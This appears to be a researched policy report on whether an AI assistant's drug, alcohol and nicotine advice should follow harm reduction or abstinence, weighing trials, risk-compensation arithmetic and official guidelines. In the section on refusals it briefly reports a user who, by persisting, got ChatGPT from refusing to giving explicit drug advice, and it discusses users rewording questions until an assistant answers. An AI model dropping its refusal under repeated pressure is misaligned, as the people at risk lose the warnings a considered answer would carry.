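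Contingency management rewards patients for abstinence but doesn't make help conditional on it. A patient who uses cocaine loses a prize but stays in treatment. This is probably the best evidence that the abstinence norm can improve health, and it avoids the expulsions that harm reduction workers object to most. Cutting down also appears to help. When Masoumeh Amin-Esmaeili and colleagues (2024) pooled data from 13 stimulant trials, people who used less without stopping had less craving and depression than people whose use didn't change, though abstinent people did better still.

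### Nicotine: a safer substitute that helps people quit

Most of the damage from cigarettes comes from the smoke, not the nicotine, so a smoker can greatly reduce the harm while staying addicted to nicotine. Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, updated in August 2026, covers 80 studies with 29,861 adults who smoked. Of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, 8 to 10 might succeed for at least six months, compared with 6 using nicotine replacement such as patches or gum, and 5 with counselling alone or no support.

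The firmest comparison is between nicotine e-cigarettes and nicotine replacement. CED Clinic's *What the Latest Evidence Shows About Nicotine E-Cigarettes for Smoking Cessation* reports that people using e-cigarettes quit at 1.61 times the rate of those using nicotine replacement (interval 1.23 to 2.12), based on 11 trials with 4,114 people. That is between one and seven more quitters per 100. Reviewers call this high-certainty evidence, and removing industry-funded trials didn't change the conclusion. A pharmacist commenting in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) notes that the trials used various kinds of nicotine replacement, so they don't show that vaping beats a patch combined with a faster-acting product and good support.

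Whether this result favors harm reduction or abstinence depends on what people are supposed to abstain from. People who switch completely give up cigarettes but usually not nicotine, at least at first. Cochrane's *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation* (2025), the previous year's edition of the review, reported that 54% of people who used e-cigarettes to quit were still using them at six months. Jamie Hartmann-Boyce, the review's senior author, says in Cochrane's *Vapes help more people quit smoking than other methods* that the switch is a transition and not an endpoint, and is now working on a review of ways to stop vaping.

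The trials found no clear increase in serious harm, but few of them followed people for more than two years. They enrolled smokers, so their results give a teenager who has never smoked no reason to vape. An assistant following either tradition would advise that teenager not to smoke or vape. At least 90 in 100 of the smokers were still smoking or had gone back to it, whichever method they tried, so an assistant should expect most people to need several attempts.

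### How far this carries over to written advice

An assistant can't prescribe methadone, hand out needles, notice that someone has stopped breathing, or award prizes for drug-free urine samples. Most of the large effects came from services that do such things, so we can't assume that an assistant would get the same results by defaulting to harm reduction. We also can't assume that it would match AA's results by defaulting to abstinence, since much of what AA offers is other people who have stopped drinking.

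Advice alone has small but measurable effects. A 2013 Cochrane review by Lindsay Stead and colleagues pooled 17 trials of brief advice from a doctor to stop smoking. If 2 or 3 in 100 smokers would quit without help, a short conversation leads another 1 to 3 to quit. The research on drinking is closer to what a chatbot does, because it includes programmes that people use on a screen. Eileen Kaner and colleagues (2017) combined 41 trials of personalised digital programmes for people who drank too much. Those who used them drank about 23 grams of alcohol a week less than people who got little or no help, or roughly two small glasses of wine. Few participants were severely dependent, and the programmes were not open-ended conversations.

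For opioids, much of the benefit of advice would have to come from referring people to treatment. Suppose 1,000 people who are dependent on heroin and out of treatment ask an assistant about their drug use, and its answers lead 20 of them to start methadone and stay on it for a year. With the larger gap from Sordo and colleagues, 25 deaths per 1,000, that would prevent about half a death. With the smaller gap of 9, it would prevent about a fifth of a death, or slightly less after accounting for the higher risk during the first weeks on methadone. A company with hundreds of millions of users could save a fair number of lives this way, but no ordinary trial would be large enough to detect the effect. The same arithmetic applies in reverse if an assistant promotes abstinence and persuades 20 people in 1,000 to leave methadone.

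How an assistant refers people to support probably matters as well. Christine Timko and colleagues (2006) randomised 345 patients at an American addiction clinic to two kinds of referral to twelve-step groups. Some got a list of meetings and encouragement to go. For the others, the counsellor also arranged contact with a group member and checked at later sessions whether they had gone. Patients given the more active referral became more involved in the groups, and their alcohol and drug problems improved more over six months. A helpline number at the end of a chatbot's answer is closer to the less active referral.

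Written advice should help most when people mainly lack information and can act on it without help. The danger of returning to an old dose after losing tolerance is probably one such case. Former prisoners interviewed for *Expected to happen* said people leave jail and go straight back to the amount they used before, and one said there was "not enough awareness" of the danger. The relative risk of vaping is probably another. In a 2026 survey by the British charity Action on Smoking and Health, reported by The Pharmaceutical Journal, 54% of adults thought vaping was at least as harmful as smoking. An assistant can correct that belief in two sentences, but a smoker still has to buy the e-cigarette and get through the first few weeks.

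## Whether safety information increases use

A warning can make each use of a drug safer and still leave a population worse off if it prompts enough people to use the drug. When making a behaviour safer leads people to do it more, researchers call this risk compensation. People who fear that precautions sound like permission are assuming that warnings have this effect.

### How large a rise would cancel the benefit

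The drug policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter proposed a formula for total harm, meaning harm across a population. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) gives it as the harm of each use, times how often each user uses, times the number of users. The last two together are the amount of use, so the formula shortens to:

total harm = amount of use × average harm per use

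If advice cuts the harm per use by a fraction *a* and raises the amount of use by a fraction *b*, total harm becomes (1 − *a*)(1 + *b*) times what it was before. Total harm falls only if *b* is less than *a*/(1 − *a*). For example, if advice makes each use 20% less harmful, a 25% rise in use cancels the benefit, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

If safety advice halved the harm per use, use could double before total harm increased, but if it cut that harm by only 2%, a rise in use of about 2% would cancel the benefit. The effect of written advice is probably closer to 2%, since most of the large health effects came from medicines and staff. If warnings do little to reduce harm, critics need to show only that they cause a small rise in drug use.

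The Institute of Medicine lists three ways lower harm could increase the number of users: more people start, fewer people quit, and more of those who had quit go back. People may also use more often. All of these depend largely on how dangerous the drug seems. Smokers drew harder on low-tar cigarettes and lost much of the expected benefit. An assistant that wrongly reassured people could likewise increase use without making it safer.

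### Why the sum matters more for an assistant

A nurse at a needle exchange can mostly ignore the possibility that safety information increases use. The clients already inject, so the nurse's advice can't make them start, and the nurse may notice if one of them begins injecting more often. An AI assistant, however, gives much the same answer to people who use a drug, people who are thinking about it and people who are only curious.

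Suppose a million people who have already decided to take a drug ask an assistant about it, and so do a million who are undecided. If the advice makes each use 10% safer, it prevents as much harm in the first group as 100,000 uninformed users would suffer. Each undecided person who takes the drug because of the answer adds 90% of an uninformed user's harm, so total harm rises if more than about 111,000 of the undecided (11%) do so. This ignores any benefit to undecided people who would have taken the drug anyway.

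A clinician whose advice tipped one in nine undecided patients towards using would probably never find out. But thousands of clinicians word their advice differently, so their mistakes partly cancel out. An assistant with a billion users can repeat the same sentence to all of them, whether it is badly worded or improved, so a company has good reason to find out what *b* is.

### What the formula leaves out

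The formula doesn't show who gets hurt. The Institute of Medicine describes research estimating that air bags cut road deaths by 14 to 26%, while deaths among pedestrians and cyclists rose. Drivers apparently responded to the added safety by driving less carefully, which harmed other people. Advice that protected adult users but led more parents to use drugs around their children could likewise lower total harm while increasing harm to children.

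In *Setting Goals for Drug Policy*, Caulkins and Reuter (1997) recommend minimising total harm, a measure that doesn't count the benefits of drug use. They point out that a strict utilitarian would count its pleasure, and might regard the fall in casual American drug use after 1980 as a loss, though most people would not count the pleasure. They also see no common unit for adding up harms as different as burglary and child abuse, so nobody can calculate the total exactly.

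*Harm Reduction: A Misnomer* argues that harm reduction programmes count overdoses and infections but leave out addiction itself and the suffering of families. The objection to such a narrow count is reasonable. The essay goes further and questions whether preventing an overdose death outweighs the harm of continued addiction. That doubt seems wrong, partly because many addicted people later stop.

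Even so, the formula helps to separate two questions that people often confuse: whether use changed and whether harm changed. A study that measures only harm can't show whether use rose or fell. Caulkins and Reuter describe a period when cocaine-related emergency visits in the United States rose sharply while surveys showed fewer people using cocaine. Fewer than 4% of the past year's users had sought emergency help, so a small group with worsening problems could have pushed visits up while many casual users stopped.

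### The dispute over naloxone laws

The best-known evidence that a safety measure backfired concerns naloxone. American states passed laws that made it easier to get, for example by letting pharmacists supply it without a prescription for a named patient. Because the states acted in different years, economists could compare the change in outcomes in a state that had just passed a law with the change over the same period in states that hadn't. This method, difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the laws.

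Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, found more opioid-related emergency visits and theft after naloxone access laws took effect, and no measurable net fall in deaths. The 2018 working paper put the rise in emergency visits at 15%. Mother Jones objected in *A New Study Says Naloxone Might Cause More Opioid Deaths. I'm Skeptical* (2018) that the error bars for the period after the laws took effect were nearly as big as the whole chart.

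Doleac and Mukherjee's *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* gives two reasons why naloxone might increase opioid use. People might take more risks because each use is less likely to kill them, or people who would have died might survive and go on using. Only the first is risk compensation. If naloxone revives a man who uses heroin again a month later, total use rises, and a formula that counts added use as a harm counts his survival as one. Emergency visits are also hard to interpret, because people trained to use naloxone are taught to call an ambulance, so an extra visit may have replaced a death at home.

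Other economists using similar methods got a different answer. In *With a Little Help from My Friends* (2017), Rees, Sabia and colleagues linked the laws to 9 to 11% fewer opioid deaths and found no increase in recreational use of prescription painkillers. In the paper's 2019 version, the fall was 9 to 10% and seemed to come from the states that adopted the laws before 2011, so it may not apply to states that adopted them later.

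*Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) offers a good explanation for the conflict. Until early 2016, most naloxone from pharmacies came as an injection that an untrained person would struggle to give. Laws letting pharmacists directly dispense it then led to only 1.41 additional pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents, and deaths from non-synthetic opioids didn't fall significantly. After a simple nasal spray arrived, there were 9.20 additional claims per 100,000 in the same states, and those deaths did fall. It is hard to see how the early laws could have raised emergency visits by 15% if they increased naloxone dispensing so little. Publicity about the laws might have changed behaviour without anyone visiting a pharmacy, but that seems unlikely.

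Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, re-analysed the original study and reported that it used wrong dates for the laws, Google search data whose origin can't be verified, and invalid statistical inference. After correcting these problems, Alexeev found that the laws did not increase opioid-related emergency admissions. Filter's *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper* adds that 15 states lacked hospital data for some quarters and that the figures for 10 states didn't match the original study's. Filter is sympathetic to harm reduction and relies on Alexeev's account, but the faults are specific enough for others to check. The claim that these laws made people use more opioids now looks weak.

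Supporters of naloxone sometimes overstate their case too. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* describes its results as consistent with earlier research against risk compensation. But deaths depend on both how much people use and how dangerous each use is. A fall in deaths shows that the overall result was good, but use may still have risen somewhat.

Studies that follow individuals come closer to measuring *b*. *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?* (Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues, 2022) reviewed seven studies with 2,578 participants. Five measured heroin use, and none of those found an overall increase after people received naloxone. But none of the seven was randomised, and people often join such programmes when they are already trying to be more careful.

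*Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training* (Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues, 2023) reduced this problem by comparing how often the same people in Melbourne injected drugs before and after training. Only 189 of the 1,328 people in the cohort had the interviews this comparison needed. After adjustment for changes in housing, income, treatment and other circumstances, they injected 9% less often after training, with a confidence interval from 31% less to 20% more. This makes a large increase unlikely, but the study can't rule out a 20% increase, which would be enough to cancel a 17% cut in harm per use.

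There are also practical reasons to doubt that naloxone encourages riskier drug use. It brings on withdrawal, which people dependent on opioids dread, and somebody else usually has to give it. But Colledge-Frisby and colleagues mention interviews in which some American patients described riskier use by themselves or their friends, so a few people may respond as critics fear.

### Needle exchange in the fentanyl era

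The most serious evidence for a harmful rise in use comes from a study of needle exchanges. Packham (2022), in *Syringe Exchange Programs and Harm Reduction*, compared 79 American counties where 86 exchanges opened between 2009 and 2016 with other counties, before and after the openings. HIV diagnoses fell by up to 18.2%, but opioid deaths rose by roughly two or three per county per year. Siegel (2022), in *Blame Overdoses on Syringe Programs?*, says Packham's paper contradicts thirty years of data and groups it with the naloxone study.

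Packham suggests that a syringe exchange could increase injecting by handing out free equipment, bringing drug users together, and possibly signaling that the police will be lenient. The rise in deaths was largest in rural and poor areas and came after fentanyl began to spread. Packham also suspects that exchanges do little to get people into treatment.

McKenna replies in *Study Claiming SSPs Increase Overdoses Overlooks Nuances of Real-World Drug Environments* that the correlation between syringe exchanges and overdoses could be spurious, and that the data don't record which services each exchange offered. *‘New evidence’ for syringe services programs?* (Lambdin, Bluthenthal and colleagues, 2023) cites three decades of research in which exchanges reduced infections without increasing drug use. Packham anticipated that reply, arguing that the older studies were often small, relied on self-reports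 and mostly predated fentanyl.

Timing is probably the biggest difficulty, because communities often open a syringe exchange in response to injecting that is already getting worse. In 2015, for instance, Indiana allowed one in Scott County after an HIV outbreak among people injecting a prescription opioid. Fentanyl also reached different places in different years, so deaths in a county could rise just after an exchange opened even if the exchange caused none of them. Packham controls for county conditions and, in some versions, for anything that affected a whole state in a given year, but those controls can't fully remove differences between two counties in the same state.

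Packham's result is a reason to keep evaluating syringe exchanges, but it provides little evidence about a chatbot's warnings, which don't supply equipment or introduce people to other users. The study also measured deaths rather than drug use, so any increase in use is an inference.

### Drug checking and test strips

Drug checking is closer to what an assistant does, because it mainly gives people information. At a festival testing service, a chemist analyses a sample and a health worker discusses the result. Fiona Measham (2019) studied such a service at an English festival and found that about a fifth of the samples were not what the buyer expected. People who had received the wrong drug were much more likely to hand it over for disposal than those who had received the right one.

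Someone who learns that a pill contains what the seller promised may also feel reassured, and take it when they would otherwise have hesitated. In an Australian study, Stephanie Murphy and colleagues (2021) asked festivalgoers about imaginary festivals with and without drug checking. Those who had never taken ecstasy reported no greater intention to take it when testing was available. This suggests that testing may not encourage new users, but what people say in a questionnaire may differ from what they do at a festival with friends.

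Fentanyl test strips let people do a simple drug check themselves. Nicholas Peiper and colleagues (2019) surveyed 125 people who injected drugs and had received strips from a syringe exchange in North Carolina. Of these, 43% said they had changed how they used drugs as a result, and those who had found fentanyl had about five times the odds of reporting a change. But 77% said that having the strips made them feel safer from overdose. Feeling safer could lead people to use more, and a negative strip doesn't rule out other dangerous contaminants. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the strips increased use.

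The Institute of Medicine quotes the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who found that drivers tend to drive faster when they have better brakes, but that no one had measured any response to changes that affect only what happens in a crash. Teaching people the signs of an overdose resembles adding a stronger guard rail, while telling someone that their pill is what they paid for resembles giving them better brakes. If the analogy holds, emergency information should raise use very little, and reassurance should raise it more.

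### What school programmes found

The best randomised evidence on drug education comes from schools, and it shows that abstinence messages may achieve little. D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) began in Los Angeles in 1983 and sent police officers into classrooms to teach children to refuse drugs. Susan Ennett and colleagues (1994) pooled eight evaluations of its main curriculum and found that it improved children's knowledge by 0.42 standard deviations but reduced drug use by only 0.06. Steven West and Keri O'Neal (2004) pooled 11 later studies and found an overall effect of about 0.02 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 51st.

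A longer study even found a hint of a backlash. Dennis Rosenbaum and Gordon Hanson (1998) followed pupils in Illinois for six years, and suburban pupils who had taken D.A.R.E. reported slightly more drug use than those who hadn't. This was a result for one subgroup and may be chance. But people who worry that safety information increases use should apply the same test to warnings against using, and the original D.A.R.E. curriculum doesn't do well on it. (The organisation has since adopted a different one.)

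The School Health and Alcohol Harm Reduction Project (SHAHRP) in Perth, Australia, taught teenagers, whether or not they drank, how to avoid harm from alcohol, and did not require them to abstain. Nyanda McBride and colleagues (2004) assigned 14 schools either to these lessons or to their usual alcohol education and followed more than 2,300 pupils for 32 months. During the two phases of teaching, pupils in the SHAHRP schools drank about 31% less than the others and were more likely not to drink at all or to drink only under supervision.

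By the last follow-up, 17 months after the lessons ended, the two groups' drinking was converging, but the SHAHRP pupils still reported 23% less harm from their own drinking than the other group. In the formula, *b* was negative at first, and harm per use seems to have stayed lower. The study included only 14 schools, so differences between them could explain some of these results. Teenagers who have just had lessons on safer drinking may also give the answers they think their teachers want.

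A much larger trial by Harry Sumnall and colleagues (2017) confirmed part of the result. They randomised 105 schools in Northern Ireland and Scotland to ordinary alcohol education or an adapted version of SHAHRP, with an added session and materials for parents. After 33 months, 17% of pupils in the programme reported recent heavy drinking, compared with 26% of the others. Less heavy drinking is the result abstinence supporters would most want. Although the programme was named for harm reduction, it had no clear effect on the harm pupils reported from their drinking.

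Studies of sex education have had similar results. The Institute of Medicine cites a 1997 review by Douglas Kirby and Karin Coyle in which none of 11 studies found that lessons on safer sex significantly increased how often teenagers had sex. Making condoms available in schools also didn't seem to increase sexual activity, but in several of the studies it didn't increase condom use either, so some of these programmes may have had no effect.

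These trials are good evidence against the claim that safety information inevitably encourages substance use among teenagers, but they don't show that a chatbot can safely give a 16-year-old precautions for an illegal drug. Most of the teenagers in Perth would have tried alcohol eventually, and they had many lessons with a teacher. A teenager asking an assistant gets one reply, may read only part of it, and may be asking about a drug none of their friends has tried.

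### Studies that could measure the effect of an answer

A before-and-after comparison of people who receive advice can't measure *b* by itself, because people tend to seek help when their drug use is at its worst, and it often improves afterwards whatever anyone tells them. In *Promoting Safe Injection Practices, Substance Use Reduction, Hepatitis C Testing*, a pilot trial of computer-tailored advice for clients of a needle exchange, the median percentage of the time that participants shared equipment fell from 24% to 3% across the whole trial, including the control group. Without a control group, a researcher might have credited the whole fall to the advice.

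This trial is probably the closest in design to a test of an AI assistant, because software gave people personalised safety advice and the researchers randomised who got it. But it was small, and 84 of its 235 participants didn't complete the follow-up survey. Among those not already trained to give naloxone, 37% of the advice group and 21% of the control group got training, but this difference could easily be due to chance. A trial this small could also miss a moderate rise in drug use.

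Caleb Banta-Green and colleagues (2019) randomised 241 emergency patients at high risk of an opioid overdose to usual care or to overdose education, brief counselling and take-home naloxone. Over the next year, the overdose rate in the intervention group was 0.83 times that in the usual-care group, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 1.40. That range includes both a large reduction and a considerable increase in overdoses, so the trial doesn't establish whether the intervention helps or harms, even though it was randomised.

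An AI company could run a large enough trial. Suppose 20% of undecided people who ask about a drug go on to take it within a month. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 21%, a trial would need about 25,600 people in each group. Few clinics could recruit that many, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could, even if many declined to take part or dropped out. To test whether recommending against use makes a difference without withholding warnings from anyone, the company could give both groups the same safety-critical information. One group's answers would open with the recommendation, and the other's would start with the precautions.

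A trial of whether an assistant's safety information increases substance use would need participants' consent, a way to track them without exposing them to the police, and independent researchers to check the results. It would exclude anyone in an emergency. It also couldn't measure the effects of safety information becoming normal across a society, which might take years to appear and might reach people who never use the assistant. To study those effects, researchers would have to compare places or periods, and they would face the same difficulties that have kept the dispute over naloxone unresolved.

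### Where people go after a refusal

There is still no direct evidence that refusal sends people to worse sources. The 2026 law review essay on pharmacists' duties found no published study of where people go after a chatbot refuses a drug question, and none seems to have appeared since. Young adults reported Google searches to Triguero Roura and Mauro, which shows that people have other sources. It doesn't show which source they turn to after a refusal, or whether some decide not to take the drug instead.

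A person whose question is refused may rephrase it or ask another assistant instead of turning to Reddit or a friend. According to the essay, Sam Nelson kept asking ChatGPT about drugs, and it refused some of his questions at first but later gave him explicit advice. One case can't show how common this is, but it fits what happened when Instagram restricted hashtags that promoted eating disorders. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues (2016) found that users switched to misspelled versions of the tags, and that posts with the new spellings contained more content about self-harm.

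How much harm a refusal does depends on what people find next. Suppose a good answer makes each use 20% less harmful and doesn't change how much people use. If refused users find nothing useful elsewhere, a refusal does as well as the answer only if it deters 20% of the use that would have followed. That figure falls to about 11% if they find advice half as good, and rises to about 27% if a forum misleads them so that each use becomes 10% more harmful than it would be with no information. If they find equally good advice on a health charity's website, they lose only some time.

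The displacement argument needs evidence about how good the other sources are, as well as about where people go. It is strongest in an emergency, when even a few minutes of searching can be dangerous, and much weaker for someone planning weeks ahead who can easily find a reliable drug information site. An assistant that declines part of a question can reduce the harm of declining by naming such a site.

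AI companies already have some of the missing data. When an update makes a model refuse more or fewer drug questions, the company could check whether people become more or less likely to rephrase the question, leave or come back. Its logs wouldn't show what people do elsewhere, but researchers could ask volunteers to record which site or person they consult next and, later, whether they took the drug. If most people reword the question until the same assistant answers it, the refusal has neither deterred them nor sent them to a worse source, and the answer they get may leave out warnings that a reply to the original question would have included.

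## Where professional bodies and governments disagree

Doctors and governments agree on a small core of advice, mainly about preventing overdose deaths and treating opioid dependence, and an AI company doesn't need to wait for new trials before having its assistant give that advice. They disagree on much of the rest. In less than two years, the US government went from promoting harm reduction at the United Nations to cutting funding for it at home.

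### What nearly all of them accept

Naloxone has the widest support. In 2012, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where 53 governments negotiate international drug policy, encouraged countries to include overdose treatment in their drug policies and to share what they knew about naloxone. The commission worked by consensus at the time, so any member could have blocked the text. Two years later, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that anyone likely to witness an opioid overdose should be able to get naloxone and learn to use it.

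The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs (2024) returned to the subject with a resolution that contains much of what an assistant might tell someone leaving detoxification. The commission lists two risk factors for overdose, which are returning to drugs after detoxification or prison and mixing drugs with alcohol or other substances. It encourages governments to distribute naloxone and provide medication-assisted treatment, and asks the UN drugs office to collect good practice on legal protection for people who call an ambulance. Russia and China voted against the resolution, but their long-standing objection was to the words "harm reduction".

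Opioid agonist treatment has almost as much support. WHO has listed methadone and buprenorphine as essential medicines since 2005, and Britain's 2017 clinical guidelines on drug misuse recommend both. But Russia bans methadone as a treatment, and Singapore moved buprenorphine into its strictest legal class in 2006 after people began injecting it. An assistant can say that these medicines are the standard treatment in most of the world, but it can't assume the user has access to them.

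WHO, the UN drugs office and the UN's HIV agency, UNAIDS, also agreed in 2009 on a package of nine measures for people who inject drugs. It includes clean needles, agonist treatment and, most relevant to an assistant, information for people who inject and their partners.

The American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM) has gone further. Its *Engagement and Retention of Nonabstinent Patients in Substance Use Treatment* (2024) recommends that treatment programmes stop requiring abstinence as a condition of starting or staying in treatment. Only 14.9% of the nearly 49 million Americans with a substance use disorder received treatment in 2022, and about 95% of the rest did not think they needed it. ASAM wants programmes to reach those people before they are ready to stop using substances, and to discharge patients only as a last resort. It makes some allowance for residential programmes.

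In the same document, ASAM tells programmes to offer education on safer use. This is probably the clearest professional support for a harm reduction default, but ASAM was addressing clinics whose staff meet their patients and can follow up, and an assistant can do neither. The professional consensus therefore applies much better to facts, such as the danger of lost tolerance, than to a plan for a particular person's drug use, because the facts are true whoever states them.

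### What they dispute

The most visible dispute is over supervised consumption sites. ASAM's *Overdose Prevention Sites* (2021) recommends pilot sites where drug users and other local people want them, with researchers measuring the effects on overdoses and crime. The American Medical Association (AMA) had called for pilots in 2017, and in 2020 it joined a court brief supporting a proposed site in Philadelphia. Neither body recommends a national rollout, and ASAM asks whether results from other countries would hold in the United States. It acknowledges critics' view that the sites signal official acceptance of drug use and do little about the damage drugs do to families and jobs. The UN agencies' package for people who inject drugs doesn't include the sites. The EU drugs agency describes them as a service that some member states provide, and leaves the choice to governments.

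This dispute matters less for an assistant than for a city council. The assistant only has to decide whether to mention a legal site already open near the user, and mentioning one is no different from giving the address of any other local health service.

American medical bodies and the federal government also disagree about test strips. ASAM recommends that treatment programmes give them out, and the Minnesota Medical Association's *New AMA Report Paints Tragic Picture of Nation’s Overdose Epidemic* summarises an AMA report that calls for distributing them widely. But SAMHSA (2026) no longer lets the organisations it funds buy strips for people who use drugs.

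Professional bodies disagree less sharply about whether people with alcohol dependence can aim for moderation, and the difference is partly one of degree. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advised in 2011 that abstinence is the right goal for most people with alcohol dependence. It accepts moderation for harmful drinkers and for some people whose dependence is mild. NICE says clinicians should strongly advise against moderation when it looks risky, but shouldn't refuse to treat a patient who disagrees. The American Psychiatric Association's 2018 guideline gives the patient's view more weight, and recommends that the patient and clinician agree on an initial goal, which can be abstinence or cutting down.

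If the person four months sober asked about having two beers at a wedding, a clinician following either guideline would find out how severe the problem had been and what the person wants before answering. If the problem had been severe, NICE would have the clinician argue for abstinence. An assistant could do the same, though it would have to rely on the person's own account.

Professional bodies and governments disagree about e-cigarettes. Since 2021, NICE has included them among the options that health workers should make available to adults who want to quit smoking, and in 2023 the British government announced free vaping kits for up to a million smokers in England. Later that year, WHO said that e-cigarettes sold as consumer products had not been shown to help people quit at the population level, and it urged governments to control them strictly. In 2019, the AMA called for a ban on all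 vaping products that the FDA had not approved for quitting, which at the time meant all of them.

Some of this disagreement arises because the organizations ask different questions. The trials in the Cochrane review tested whether e-cigarettes help smokers who are trying to quit, and found that they do. WHO was also worried about teenagers who would never have smoked, and about companies that sell both cigarettes and vapes. A government has to weigh the benefit to smokers against the risk to teenagers, but an assistant talking to a 50-year-old smoker can just give that person the trial results.

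Treatment guidelines have little to offer an adult without a disorder who plans to take a party drug, because that person isn't a patient. The American Society of Addiction Medicine does note that people at risk of an overdose may not have a disorder, and it wants services such as naloxone to be available outside treatment. For legal drugs, official advice to people without a disorder is routine. Britain's chief medical officers publish a weekly limit for low-risk drinking. Canada's lower-risk cannabis guidelines, which major medical and public health bodies endorsed in 2017, first state that abstaining is the surest way to avoid harm. For people who choose to use cannabis, they recommend avoiding the most potent products and waiting until at least age 16 to start.

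In practice, the guidelines follow the recommendation policy, since they advise against use but still give the warnings. Official advice is much rarer for illegal drugs. One exception is the Netherlands, where the government has funded a national drug-checking service since the 1990s. Anyone can use the service, whether or not they have a disorder, and they don't have to promise to stop taking drugs.

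| Disputed practice | Bodies in favour | Bodies opposed or more cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised consumption | ASAM and the AMA, for pilot sites | EU drugs agency (leaves it to governments); UN agencies (not in their package) |
| Test strips for people who use drugs | ASAM, AMA | SAMHSA, since April 2026 |
| Moderation as a goal in alcohol dependence | American Psychiatric Association, if patient and clinician agree | NICE, except in some mild cases |
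| E-cigarettes for quitting smoking | NICE | WHO, AMA |
| Education on safer drug use | ASAM, for patients; WHO and the UN drugs office, for people who inject | Few medical bodies oppose it, but few address people without a disorder |

### Votes at the United Nations

Governments have disagreed over the phrase "harm reduction" as well as the practices it describes. In 2009, a group of countries tried to put the phrase into a UN declaration on drugs, but others, notably Russia and the United States, blocked it, and the final text referred to "related support services" instead. Germany then announced on behalf of 25 countries that they would interpret the substitute phrase as including harm reduction, according to IDPC's *Stubborn progress in a fractured system* (2026), an account by the outgoing director of a network that campaigns for drug policy reform.

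The phrase "harm reduction" first appeared in a Commission on Narcotic Drugs resolution in March 2024. The United States proposed the resolution after domestic overdose deaths changed its position. According to IDPC's *‘Harm reduction’ takes centre stage as UN drug policy breaks free* (2024), negotiators cut nine references to harm reduction down to one and removed any mention of drug checking. The remaining reference covers only measures that a country's law permits and its drug policy already includes. The resolution passed by 38 votes to two, with Russia and China against and six countries abstaining. UNAIDS (2024) welcomed it as recognition that harm reduction is an important part of public health, though the heavily qualified wording gives that reading limited support.

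In 2025 the commission voted on every resolution, because the new US administration objected to references to gender, the UN's development goals and WHO. In March 2026, Finland and Norway proposed a resolution on public health that mentioned harm reduction twice. It passed with 45 votes, including China's. Burkina Faso and Qatar abstained. Only the United States and Argentina voted against it, although both had voted for the 2024 text. The United States now argued that harm reduction "contributes to the normalisation of drug use". A footnote in the resolution states that harm reduction is "not a universally agreed" concept among member states.

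Even IDPC, which campaigned for the wording, suspects that some of the support came from a wish to isolate the United States. A vote commits a government to very little. Singapore voted for the 2024 resolution but keeps some of the strictest drug laws in the world. National policies may be a better measure. EHRA (2026), a Eurasian harm reduction network, published remarks by a speaker who said that 112 countries mention harm reduction in their national policies. That is more than half of the world's countries.

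UN agencies don't agree either. IDPC's *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026) reports that the UN drugs office accused "certain agencies" of promoting guidance that departs from the drug treaties, apparently meaning the UN's human rights office and its development programme. The UN's independent expert on the right to health had tried in a UN report to align harm reduction with that right. An AI company that told its assistant to follow the UN would have to choose an agency. It might later have to change that choice, because a panel of independent experts is now preparing recommendations on the future of the whole treaty system.

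### The American reversal

On 24 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on crime and disorder that directed the health secretary to ensure that grants from SAMHSA, the federal agency for substance use, did not pay for "harm reduction" or "safe consumption" efforts that "only facilitate illegal drug use". Five days later, SAMHSA (2025) told grantees in a letter that they could no longer buy syringes or pipes with grant money, but could still buy naloxone, wound care supplies and fentanyl test strips. The agency also supported wider access to medicines for opioid use disorder.

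In that letter, SAMHSA complained that people had grouped naloxone with an "ideological concept of harm reduction", and that this had kept it out of some communities. The administration kept several harm reduction practices but rejected the name.

A second order, on 29 January 2026, created the Great American Recovery Initiative to coordinate federal work on addiction. On 24 April 2026, SAMHSA stopped funding test strips for people who use drugs. It also ruled out "overdose hotlines" that mainly keep people company by phone or online while they take drugs. Naloxone, overdose training and home tests for HIV and hepatitis stayed on the approved list.

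The rule was still causing problems in November. *'A Hard Time' as Federal Cuts Hobble Efforts To Stop Overdoses* (Sisk, 2026) describes a volunteer group in Greenville, North Carolina, that had received a little more than $15,000 a year in federal money, mostly for test strips. Its 81-year-old director now pays for the strips partly with her Social Security. They remain legal almost everywhere in the country, since at least 46 states had legalised them by August 2024.

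American medical bodies have not followed the government. ASAM's *National Advocacy* page still listed its statement on overdose prevention sites in mid-2026. In its latest report on the overdose epidemic, summarised in AMA (2025), the AMA emphasises naloxone and urges policymakers to remove barriers to treatment. It reports about 75,000 overdose deaths in 2024, down from more than 110,000 the year before. That fall came entirely before the 2025 order, though each side could claim some credit for it.

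These letters control grants and do not restrict what a private company's assistant may tell people. They would matter to a charity building a chatbot with federal money. The ban on a "virtual or telephonic companion" would probably cover a chatbot whose main purpose was to stay with people while they used drugs. A chatbot that taught people to recognise an overdose and give naloxone would be much closer to the training SAMHSA still funds.

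The letters also show the risk of tying an assistant's advice to official policy. The agency excluded test strips nine months after approving them, and its second letter cited no new evidence about the strips. An assistant that followed federal guidance would have changed its answer in April 2026 for no medical reason.

### Portugal, Alberta and Singapore

In 2001 Portugal decriminalised the possession of small amounts of any drug for personal use. The police send people caught with these amounts to a local panel, which can refer them to treatment. A law from the same year provides for harm reduction services. An assistant in Portugal could follow national policy by giving safety information and mentioning treatment in the same reply.

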